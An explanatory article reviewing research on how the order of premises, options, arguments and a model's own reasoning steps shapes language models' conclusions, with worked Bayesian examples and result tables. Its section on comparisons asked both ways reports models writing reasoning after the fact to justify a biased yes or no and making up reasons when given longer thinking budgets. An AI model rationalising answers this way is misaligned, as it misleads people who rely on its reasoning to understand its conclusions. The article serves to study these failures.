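# How the Order of a Model's Own Reasoning Steps Affects Its Conclusions

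## What it means for the order of reasoning to matter

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could follow the existing text. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. In this process, called autoregressive generation, each new token depends on the tokens before it, including those the model has just written. The model cannot erase an earlier sentence, though it can write a correction later.

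A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. At first, researchers had to ask for it with prompts such as "Let's think step by step". Developers now train models to write long chains of thought unasked, and models trained this way are called reasoning models. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and no longer let users switch the reasoning off. A trace is one complete chain of thought for one question, and a prefix is the part of a trace from its start to a chosen point.

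A question rarely determines the order of a model's reasoning trace. A model judging a legal dispute can begin with the plaintiff's arguments or the defendant's, and a model working through a proof by cases can begin with the even numbers or the odd ones. Because earlier steps influence later ones, the starting point might affect the conclusion. An order effect is a change in the conclusion caused by considering the same material in a different order. Path dependence is the broader influence of earlier steps on which later steps the model writes and how it weighs them. Any useful trace has some path dependence, because there would be little point in writing steps down if they didn't affect later ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether path dependence produces order effects and how large they are.

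### Where an early step can act

Write Q for the question, R for the trace and A for the answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the process into two stages, writing the trace and then answering in the light of it:

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

The left side is the probability that the model, given the question, writes this particular trace and then gives this particular answer. If the trace has n steps, the first factor on the right expands further:

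P(R | Q) = P(r₁ | Q) × P(r₂ | Q, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

The first step, r₁, appears in every one of these factors and in the answer factor P(A | Q, R). In a 50-step trace, the model conditions on r₁ when generating each of the 49 later steps and the answer, but it conditions on the last step only when generating the answer. An early step can therefore affect the answer both directly and by changing the steps that follow it.

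This influence may still be small. A model might write a clumsy first step and then produce much the same second step it would have produced anyway. The expansion is an identity that holds for anything that writes in sequence, including a perfect reasoner. Order has no effect only if different arrangements of the same material lead to the same answer probabilities, and autoregressive generation does not enforce that condition. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, uses the position of each token in a sequence. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) points out that transformers often change their next-token probabilities when the same examples arrive in a different order.

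Wan and colleagues also add a term B for the model's belief before it reasons, which they approximate by the probability it gives each answer when it has to answer directly. Belief can affect both stages, so the product becomes P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B). This makes it harder to show that a first step influences the conclusion, because the model's initial belief may shape both. The first step would then predict the conclusion without having caused it.

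### Prompt order, writing order and reading order

Three different things can go by the name of order here.

Prompt order is the order of the material that the user supplies, such as premises, documents or answer options. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions changed 17.8% of the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and 11.0% of those of Gemma 4 12B. Writing order is the order in which the model addresses arguments, cases or subgoals in its own trace. It affects the answer mainly through P(R | Q), by changing which steps the model writes. Reading order is the order in which the model reads the steps of a finished trace when it produces the answer. It affects the answer through P(A | Q, R).

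The order of the prompt, the order in which a model writes its reasoning steps, and the order in which it reads them can each matter without the others. A model that writes no trace can still favour whichever option comes first in the prompt. Writing order can matter alone when a bad first step leads the model into further errors, but the finished trace gives the result so plainly that rearranging its lines would not change the answer. Reading order can matter alone too, since a model might write the same steps wherever it starts and then give most weight to whichever comes last. In an ordinary run, writing order and reading order are the same, because the model reads its trace in the order it wrote it. To separate them, an experimenter has to rearrange the finished trace.

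### Dependence is not an order effect

Some reasoning steps must come in a particular order because later steps depend on earlier ones. To solve 2x + 6 = 14, one subtracts 6 to get 2x = 8 and then halves to get x = 4. A model that starts by writing "x = 4" has guessed, and if it is wrong more often than with the usual derivation, that should not be called a bias. Likewise, a lemma must precede its use. Chlon and colleagues call an order task-preserving if changing it leaves the relevant information unchanged, as with a set of independent observations, and semantic if position carries meaning, as when the instructions give the first example a special role. A change of answer counts against the reasoner only when the order is task-preserving.

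The distinction is less clear when a model searches under a length limit. It may have room to finish only if it tries the promising subgoal early. The conclusion then depends on order, so the definition above covers this case, but the model fails because it runs out of space, not because it misjudges evidence.

The order in which a reasoner considers independent pieces of evidence should not change its conclusion. Suppose a reasoner must decide whether a claim is true and starts at odds of 1:1, or 50%. It receives two independent pieces of evidence. The strength of each is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One piece has a ratio of 3 and favours the claim, and the other has a ratio of 1/2 and counts against it. Under Bayes' rule, the reasoner multiplies its odds by each ratio. In either order, it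 gets 1 × 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which is odds of 3:2, or 60%. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (Jacobs, 2025) proves the general rule and illustrates it with two bird counts. Swapping the counts does not change the final estimate of the species mix, even though one was made a year after the other.

A second reasoner follows the same rule with one flaw. When evidence opposes its current lean, the reasoner uses the square root of the ratio, which halves the weight of that evidence on a logarithmic scale. At even odds it has no lean, so the first piece of evidence counts in full.

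| Reasoner | Order of evidence | After the first piece | After the second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3, then 1/2 | 75% | 60% |
| Ideal | 1/2, then 3 | 33% | 60% |
| Flawed | 3, then 1/2 | 75% | 68% |
| Flawed | 1/2, then 3 | 33% | 46% |

With the favourable evidence first, the flawed reasoner multiplies 3 by √(1/2), gets odds of about 2.12, or a probability of 68%, and accepts the claim. With the unfavourable evidence first, it multiplies 1/2 by √3, gets odds of about 0.87, or a probability of 46%, and rejects the claim.

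*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a similar agent, which also starts at even odds. When a signal contradicts the agent's current view, the agent misreads it as support with some probability. If the bias is severe enough or the signals are weak enough, the agent may become almost certain of a falsehood even after an infinite amount of evidence. The square-root reasoner never reverses a signal, but more evidence can also push it towards the wrong conclusion and make the order effect worse. After ten independent pairs like the one above, each with the unfavourable piece first, the ideal reasoner ends at 98% and the square-root reasoner at 19%.

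One has to look at the direction of an order effect to tell stubbornness from forgetfulness, because both can produce the same gap between two orders. A forgetful reasoner that takes the square root of whichever ratio came earlier ends at 46% when the favourable piece comes first and at 68% when it comes last. For the stubborn reasoner, the two figures are reversed.

Language models fail the exact standard. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a Gaussian process (a standard statistical model) reached the same final state for a fixed set of observations, while a language model could reach different final states depending on their order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a cleaner test of whether earlier or later evidence has more effect. The same item of evidence appeared at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 among ten items, with identical neutral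 filler in the other positions. In four model configurations, including both modes of Qwen3, the item moved the stated belief further when it came first.

A model can violate order invariance and still forecast well. Chlon and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model predict the next symbol in a random binary sequence after 256 examples. The log loss of its predictions, adjusted slightly so that no symbol had zero probability, was only about 0.02 bits per symbol higher than that of the exact Bayesian forecast. A small shift in probability matters most when the decision is close, as in the two-evidence example.

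### What each kind of study can show

Observational studies look for patterns in reasoning traces without altering them. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 traces for each of 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others. They had the model answer from its first step alone and compared that answer with its final one. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the correctness of the two answers had a correlation of 0.60. Difficulty could produce this correlation, because a hard problem can make both answers wrong, but the correlation also appeared among problems of similar difficulty. Another possible explanation is that the model already leaned toward an answer before it wrote the first step.

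Altering a step comes closer to showing what causes a model's conclusion. Liao and colleagues took the model's own correct solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and put the rest back as the first step of a new trace. In a second version, they also changed the answer figure by 1 or 10 wherever it remained in the working. Accuracy was 94.8% after the correct step and 28.5% after the altered one. The drop demonstrates path dependence but not an order effect, because the two versions differ in content, and a false statement can mislead a reasoner wherever it appears.

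An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have either ignored the altered step or corrected it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) argues that a changed answer supports a causal role for the trace, while an unchanged one suggests that the trace may be decorative. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), however, a trace says that a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the experimenter changes the 3 to a 7. The model may carry the error forward and report 12, continue with 8 as though nothing had happened, or notice the mistake and correct it. The last two responses both give 8, although only the correction involves reading the altered step carefully.

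In truncation, the experimenter cuts the trace at some point, without adding anything false, and makes the model answer at once, a procedure known as forced answering. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, prefer it to altering steps because the effect of an alteration depends on how the model interprets the changed text. They cut after every sentence and track the probability of the forced answer. The commitment boundary is the step at which that probability makes its largest jump, after which the answer is usually stable. The experimenter has to enforce the immediate answer, because models don't reliably follow an instruction to give one. When Ariel and colleagues told 29 open-weight models "Do not show any working under any circumstances", the models still answered at length a third of the time, so the evaluators wrote the opening of the answer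 themselves and stopped the model a few words later. Truncation can show when a decision is made within one trace, but not whether another order of steps would have led to a different decision.

Shuffling changes only the order of the steps. In an example from *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026), the original steps are to identify the equation, square both sides and solve for x, and the shuffled version begins with "solve for x". Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, feed shuffled traces back to the model that wrote them and force an immediate answer. This isolates P(A | Q, R), because a model that can write freely may solve the problem again. Without any trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46% of problems from the 2025 AIME right when it could write freely, and none when it had to answer immediately. Under forced answering, shuffling the lines changed the accuracy of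 three models on those problems by one point or less. This is compatible with the collapse after an altered first step, because a shuffled trace already contains the results that the original writing order led to. The test therefore covers only the order in which the model reads the steps.

The most direct way to test whether writing order matters is to prescribe it, through instructions or training. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models gave substantially different probability estimates depending on whether they had to state likelihoods before or after their prior and final probabilities. Reversing the order can also show that a result does not depend on it. *DERELAB* (2026) reports that six models handled evidence that fitted an earlier conclusion better than evidence against it, and the gap was as large or larger when the models answered the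 two test questions in reverse order. Their accuracy in judging how the new evidence affected the conclusion was less robust to the reversal, and for three of the models it dropped substantially. It is difficult to change only the order in such tests. In one comparison in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, the two versions of a scenario also differed in phrasing, so the experiment could not separate the effects of order and phrasing.

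## Experiments that reorder the premises, arguments and options a model is given

Experimenters can change order alone more easily in the prompt than in instructions about how to reason, because they can swap two premises or two answer options without changing their wording. The swap also tends to reorder the reasoning, because models usually take up material in the order they read it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The reasoning trace began with the river, but when they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it began with the salt flat. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) describes a more general link between prompt order and reasoning. Moving the relevant material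 mostly shifts which tokens a model outputs when it only has to look something up, but tends to change the whole chain of thought when it has to reason, which the paper calls "thought-shifting".

Reordering the prompt tests the effect of reasoning order only indirectly, though. A new prompt order can change the first step, a later step or the final weighing, and it can affect the answer even when the model writes no reasoning. A changed answer shows that the model is sensitive to order, but not which of these caused the change. Error patterns can help narrow this down, as can comparing the same model with and without reasoning.

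### Premises

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) uses logic puzzles generated from nonsense words. Each puzzle gives facts ("Alice is kone"), rules ("If jag and kone, then thoxe") and a conclusion to prove. Every conclusion was provable, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole written proof was valid. The forward condition lists the rules in the order the proof uses them, the backward condition reverses that list, and three shuffled conditions fall in between. The table gives the share of correct proofs for puzzles that need 12 rules and contain no irrelevant ones. The middle column is for the shuffle that has roughly no correlation with the proof's order.

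| Model | Forward | Shuffled | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

All four models did best with the forward order, but they differed on the other orders. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the list moved away from the forward order. GPT-4-turbo scored lowest, at 76.0%, on the shuffle closest to the forward order, and generally did better with a fully reversed list, which suits a proof that works back from its goal. Adding irrelevant rules increased the effect of order in both of these models.

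The errors suggest that the order of the rules affects the models' conclusions by changing their written reasoning. The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they sometimes invented the fact it needed. PaLM 2-L invented a fact in 8.5% of its answers with the forward order and in 30.0% with the backward order.

Chen and colleagues then rewrote 220 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, so that the sentences came in a different order but the answer stayed the same. They called the result R-GSM. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, loses 10 bills while getting home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it into 5-dollar bills, ending up with 240 of them. The reordered version mentions the lost bills just before the final question, though it still says that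 he lost them on the way home. In the trace printed in the paper, the model halves the 50 bills, triples the money, changes it into 300 five-dollar bills and only then subtracts 10, for an answer of 290. It followed the order of the sentences, although the correct order of the calculations had not changed.

After reordering, accuracy on R-GSM fell from 94.1% to 85.0% for GPT-4-turbo, from 67.3% to 51.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo, and by 7 and 11 points for the other two models. These figures probably overstate the effect of an arbitrary reordering, because the researchers had a program search for an order that made a model fail, and they could use that order in the rewritten problem if it preserved the answer.

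None of these four models is a reasoning model, and all are now several generations old. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models, four of them newer releases, on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It moved whole problems within a long context but did not reorder their premises. Accuracy could drop sharply when the problem was no longer at the end of the context. The paper also examined 11 popular long-context benchmarks and found none that controls the position of a reasoning task, the surrounding filler and the total length together, so readers can learn little about this weakness from published scores.

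### Arguments from opposing parties

Unlike logic puzzles, which have the same correct answer in any order, the disputes that Suttle and Lillis (2026) used in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* are ones on which experts disagree. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side. Twenty model set-ups, some of which also served as advocates, acted as judges. Each read the facts and one argument per party, then named a winner. To test for order effects, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials that paired GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 as advocates, with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. This was the most unequal pairing, so position should have mattered least.

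The winner changed in 11.2% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 57.8% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. The other set-ups fell in between, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16% to 18% and GPT-5.1 at 14% to 17%. A steady preference for the party in one position explains only some of these changes. By the reported p-values, seven of the 20 set-ups significantly favored one position, and five of those favored the party presented second. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning reversed more than half of its verdicts despite having almost no position preference, choosing the first party in 51.3% of trials.

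Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. As a control, Suttle and Lillis presented the cases without any arguments and recorded how often each model returned its more common verdict. The figures ranged from 71% to 97%, and Suttle and Lillis conclude that reordering has an effect well beyond this instability in almost all set-ups. Their comparison overstates the effect of order, though, because a model that returns its usual verdict 92% of the time can give different verdicts on two runs in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 of cases, or about 15%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had that consistency with the larger of its two thinking budgets, so the 11.2% of its verdicts that changed after reordering may just be noise.

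Noise doesn't explain the changes well for some of the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger thinking budget, was 97% consistent, which allows about 6% disagreement, but it changed 18.1% of its verdicts. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, the corresponding figures are 11% and 25.9%. Repeating the identical prompt, including the arguments, would have been a better control, because the arguments may themselves make a verdict more or less stable. We also can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the judge models discussed the parties in the new order.

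### The same comparison asked both ways

Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 pairs of questions like the one about the river and the salt flat. Each pair asks for the same comparison in both directions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", so a consistent model must answer yes to one and no to the other. They sampled ten answers to each question from each of 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash said no in 99% of runs when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, and in 63% of runs when asked the reverse. It rejected the first claim because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When it rejected the reverse, it no longer used the hemispheres and argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

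A pair counted as inconsistent only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean toward yes or no by at least 5 points across the whole group of similar questions, and that lean had to favor the wrong answer on the question it got wrong more often. These strict conditions make the rates below conservative.

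| Model | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before instruction training | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking budget of 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

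All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. The reasoning models have the lowest rates, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from 1.84% to 0.04% when it could think before answering. Its rate rose slightly when the thinking budget was increased to 64,000 tokens, because on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information, it wrote a longer trace and made up reasons for a yes or a no. Across the models, trace length had almost no correlation with inconsistency (r = 0.009).

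It isn't clear that the order of reasoning has much to do with these contradictions. Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models are biased toward yes or no for a given type of question and then write reasoning to suit that answer. If so, swapping X and Y matters only because it changes which answer is correct. They also consider another explanation, that the new wording may lead the model to use different facts in its trace, and that those facts may change its answer. Two observations count against this. Models sometimes kept their facts fixed for one version and altered them for the other, and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, could partly detect the bias before the trace began. The researchers say that they haven't definitively established the direction of causation.

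### Evidence that arrives turn by turn

In the experiments above, the model has all the material before it writes anything. *DERELAB* instead reveals facts one at a time. The model first reads some default rules, which hold unless there is an exception (for example, birds fly unless they are penguins). The rules in *DERELAB* are about invented things with invented names, so remembered facts don't help. Each turn then adds a fact, and the model has to say whether a hypothesis still holds.

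The main measure, the gap, is the model's accuracy when a new fact supports its current "yes" minus its accuracy when the new fact defeats it. A model that always repeated its last answer would have a gap of 1.0. GPT-5.1, run as a standard model, had a gap of 0.94. It answered correctly on only 3.5% of the turns that should have overturned a "yes".

Qwen3-32B had a gap of 0.67 with thinking off and 0.01 with thinking on. In conversations where the correct answer changed, it kept its initial answer throughout 48% of the time without thinking and 3% of the time with it. But GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 0.67 too. It correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis, but gave the right answer about the hypothesis on only 20.3% of the same turns. Its gap disappeared on simpler problems about properties that pass down a hierarchy of categories. The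 study tested only these two reasoning configurations, so it can't show how often thinking fixes the problem.

A model with a large gap resembles the stubborn reasoner in the earlier two-evidence example. However, the main experiments measured the resistance that would produce an order effect. They did not present the same facts in two orders, so they did not measure the size of the effect.

### Position bias and the length of reasoning

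Researchers disagree about whether reasoning reduces position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in a list. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found that it usually does. They used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, then C, then D, and measured the bias as the difference between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies. The table gives that difference in percentage points for non-thinking models, with direct answers and with "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt.

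| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The spread shrank for six of the eight models. It grew for DeepSeek-V3.2, but with that model's thinking mode on, accuracy was nearly even across positions. GPT-5.2 is a stronger exception, because with five worked examples in the prompt, its spread rose from 2.2 points for direct answers to 8.1 points with reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning was also less reliable outside English, and GPT-5.2 still had a spread of 20.8 points in Chinese. In a separate test, Li and colleagues hid the one useful document among 19 others, and thinking again made accuracy more even across positions.

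Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, got nearly the opposite result from four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The models chose between two investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and risk. Their estimates of how much the first position adds to the log-odds of choosing a portfolio imply that Llama 3.1 8B would choose the first of two equally attractive portfolios about 54% of the time when it answered directly and 93% of the time when it explained its reasoning first. The figure rose from 59% to 82% for Ministral 3 8B and from 67% to 89% for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3-8B it fell from 58% to 24%, a stronger bias toward the second portfolio. This reversal deserves less weight because Qwen3-8B's bias when it answered directly also changed direction when the researchers sampled the portfolios differently.

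Reasoning generally made the models more decisive, which by itself inflates any effect measured in log-odds. Dividing the position effect by the weight the model gives to expected return corrects for this. On this scale, putting an option first had the same effect on Llama as adding 4.5 percentage points to the option's expected return when the model did not reason, and 14.4 points when it did. The bias also grew on this scale in the other three models, so decisiveness does not account for the result.

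*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) adds that position bias rose with the length of the trace in 12 of the 13 configurations it examined.

The apparent conflict between these findings probably has more to do with the kind of question than with model size. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-8B was tested in both of the experiments that compared reasoning with direct answers, and its bias fell a little on exam questions but grew on portfolios. An exam question has a correct answer, and once the reasoning finds it, its place in the list should stop mattering. Two portfolios may be about equally good, and the model then has to find reasons for choosing one. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found this contrast within a single study. Reasoning models acting as judges favoured the last option when they compared responses by human preference, but were much less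 affected by position on factual questions. The legal cases also fit this explanation. Suttle and Lillis tested ten pairs of similar set-ups that differed in how much they reasoned. In seven pairs, the set-up with more reasoning changed its verdict more often after the swap, although most of the differences were small.

The measures also differ. Li and colleagues compare total accuracies, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. This may be one reason their spread for Qwen3-8B is only 5 to 7 points, while shuffling the options in *Consider, Then Choose* changed 17.8% of that model's answers. Comparing reasoning with direct answers also differs from comparing long traces with short ones, because a model could be less biased when it reasons than when it doesn't and still be most biased in its longest traces.

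Difficulty alone could produce that pattern. Buchanan and Foster counted how often seven models, answering directly, chose the same position after two portfolios were swapped. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were equally attractive by the model's own estimated preferences. Suppose a reasoning model had the same rates and wrote 500 tokens on clear choices and 3,000 on near-ties. Position would decide none of the answers after short traces and 42% of those after long ones, even if the extra 2,500 tokens had no effect.

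*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about why certain questions produce long traces. It found that a reasoning model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it reads a question, often without writing it down, and tends to reflect excessively when its later reasoning conflicts with that guess. If the order of the options influences the guess, the guess could cause both the long trace and the biased answer.

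For other kinds of bias, the correlation with trace length is weak or runs the other way. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that longer traces went with more wrong answers on tests of social stereotypes, but the correlations between length and correctness were only −0.15 to −0.23. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that, for most models, longer traces went with less bias in numerical estimates that a model's own values can distort. The paper warns against concluding that length helps, because the models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that conflicted with their values, so the direction of the early estimate influenced the length.

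A stronger test keeps the question fixed and varies the amount of reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) did this with cognitive-bias tests on seven models, setting limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens for those that could reason. Because a model can stop well short of its limit, the researchers also counted the tokens it used. No model's bias reliably declined as it reasoned more, and no reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart. This is evidence that longer reasoning is not a general remedy for bias, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning makes bias worse. *More Thinking, More Bias* also includes a truncation test, which keeps the question fixed by cutting one reasoning trace at several points. This method can show whether a preference for a position grows as the reasoning proceeds.

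## What unaltered reasoning shows about first answers and first opinions

Researchers can also compare how a reasoning trace begins and ends without altering the prompt or the reasoning. Such studies describe ordinary reasoning, but the beginning and ending can agree even if the beginning didn't influence the ending. Researchers can check whether the early and final answers are correct if the question has a known answer, and otherwise measure whether the model's opinion moves in a predictable direction as it reasons.

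### First steps in competition mathematics

Liao and colleagues, who found the correlation of 0.60 between first and final answers on AIME problems, ended the first step where the model first wrote "Alternatively". That word often marks a change of approach, while "Wait" appears too often to be a useful marker and "Let me verify" appears too rarely. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 38 of the 60 problems on some attempts but not others, and Qwen3-8B did so on 37. The DeepSeek model's final accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower when the answer it was forced to give after the first step was wrong than when it was right. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

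A first step defined this way can contain much of the solution. The 53 wrong first steps that the researchers later kept for a benchmark averaged 1,355 tokens, and the longest had 3,928. If "Alternatively" appears late, the model has done most of its work before the first step ends. If it never appears, the first step is the whole trace, so the first and final answers agree almost automatically. For this reason, the researchers switched to a fixed length of 512 tokens for their work on early pruning, which discards unpromising traces.

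The first step was also the most similar in wording to the final write-up. This adds little evidence, because a model tends to restate the problem both when it starts and when it writes up its solution.

### How much of the gap difficulty can explain

To see how large a gap difficulty alone could produce, imagine 200 questions, half easy and half hard. A model gets easy questions right 90% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time. It answers each question twice, and its second answer doesn't depend on its first.

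| Questions | First answer right | Final answer also right | First answer wrong | Final answer right anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 hard | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| All 200 | 110 | 85 (77%) | 90 | 25 (28%) |

Final accuracy is 77% after a right first answer and 28% after a wrong one. The first answer has no effect on the final one, but the two have a correlation of 0.49 because a right first answer is a sign that the question was probably easy.

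In this example, sorting the questions by difficulty removes the gap. Final accuracy is 90% on the easy questions and 20% on the hard ones, whatever the first answer was. Liao and colleagues similarly grouped the problems in their real data by how often the model solved each one in 64 attempts: up to 33% of the time, 33% to 67%, or more than 67%. The gap was 43 points in the hardest group and 33 points in the easiest.

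These groups are broad, so problems within each one still vary in difficulty, but that variation can't explain the whole 43-point gap in the hardest group. The model solved each problem in that group at most 33% of the time overall. If the first answer had no influence, final accuracy after right first answers and after wrong ones would each be a weighted average of those success rates, so both would lie between 0% and 33%. With a 43-point gap, traces with a right first answer must have succeeded at least 43% of the time.

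The easiest group is less conclusive because its gap is right at the limit of what difficulty alone could produce. For difficulty to explain it, nearly all the right first answers would have to come from problems the model almost always solved, and nearly all the wrong ones from problems it solved about 67% of the time. That is possible but very unlikely.

At least for the hard problems, then, first and final answers must be linked within individual questions. This also answers the objection that the model may have leaned toward an answer before it wrote anything. For any one question, all 64 traces start from the same model and prompt, so they share the same initial lean and differ only because tokens are picked at random. If the traces that start well still end well more often, the text of the first step must have affected the result. Comparing traces within each question, instead of within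 three broad groups, would have measured the size of this effect directly.

Like the results from altered first steps, this is evidence of path dependence but not of an order effect, because the traces differ in content. It also does not show that the first step matters more than the second, since a correct derivation anywhere in a trace should help the model reach the correct answer.

### What models do after their first complete answer

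Many traces contain several candidate answers before the final one. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what happens after the first candidate. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another language model to find the candidate answers. People checked 426 of these and accepted 94%.

Kang and colleagues call the reasoning between two successive candidates a reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and typically less than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The table shows how accurate each model's first candidate and final answer were, averaged over the five problem sets, and the average number of tokens the model wrote before and after its first candidate.

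| Model | First candidate | Final answer | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 6,149 | 1,259 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 8,692 | 2,240 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 7,900 | 2,633 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
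| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |

All the reflection after the first candidate raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 90% figure understates how often the models correct a wrong first answer. Most first candidates were right, so even a perfect checker would have confirmed them. Models also repeat their answers. Magistral gave more than nine candidates per trace on MATH-500, the easiest set. If a model corrects a mistake once and then restates the right answer seven times, only one of its eight reflections counts as a correction. Comparing the gain with the number of wrong first candidates is more informative. For Qwen3-8B, 18.8% of first candidates were wrong and the net gain was 3.5 points, so the model must have corrected at least 19% of the wrong ones. For the other models, the same calculation gives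 minimums of 7% to 17%.

The averages also combine problem sets with different results. Reflection added between 3.4 and 8.6 points on Olympiad Bench, while on the 2024 AIME the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.1. Part of the Olympiad gain may come more from format than from reasoning. AIME answers are always whole numbers, but Olympiad answers come in many forms, and a scoring program may reject a correct first candidate because of how the model wrote it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports something similar for DeepSeek-R1, whose later checks corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the format.

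The first candidate also comes late, after the eight models have written between 59% and 85% of their tokens. A model that sticks to its first candidate is usually keeping the result of several thousand tokens of work, in which it may have tried and dropped several approaches. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how much the opening steps matter, and it doesn't conflict with the 40-point gap that Liao and colleagues found.

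Kang and colleagues then asked why models do better after training on traces with a lot of reflection, if reflection so rarely changes an answer. They cut correct traces at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, and trained two small models to imitate them. Each training set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest traces covered only about half as many questions as the set with the shortest. The models trained on six-candidate traces from Qwen3-8B still scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on one-candidate traces. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3.

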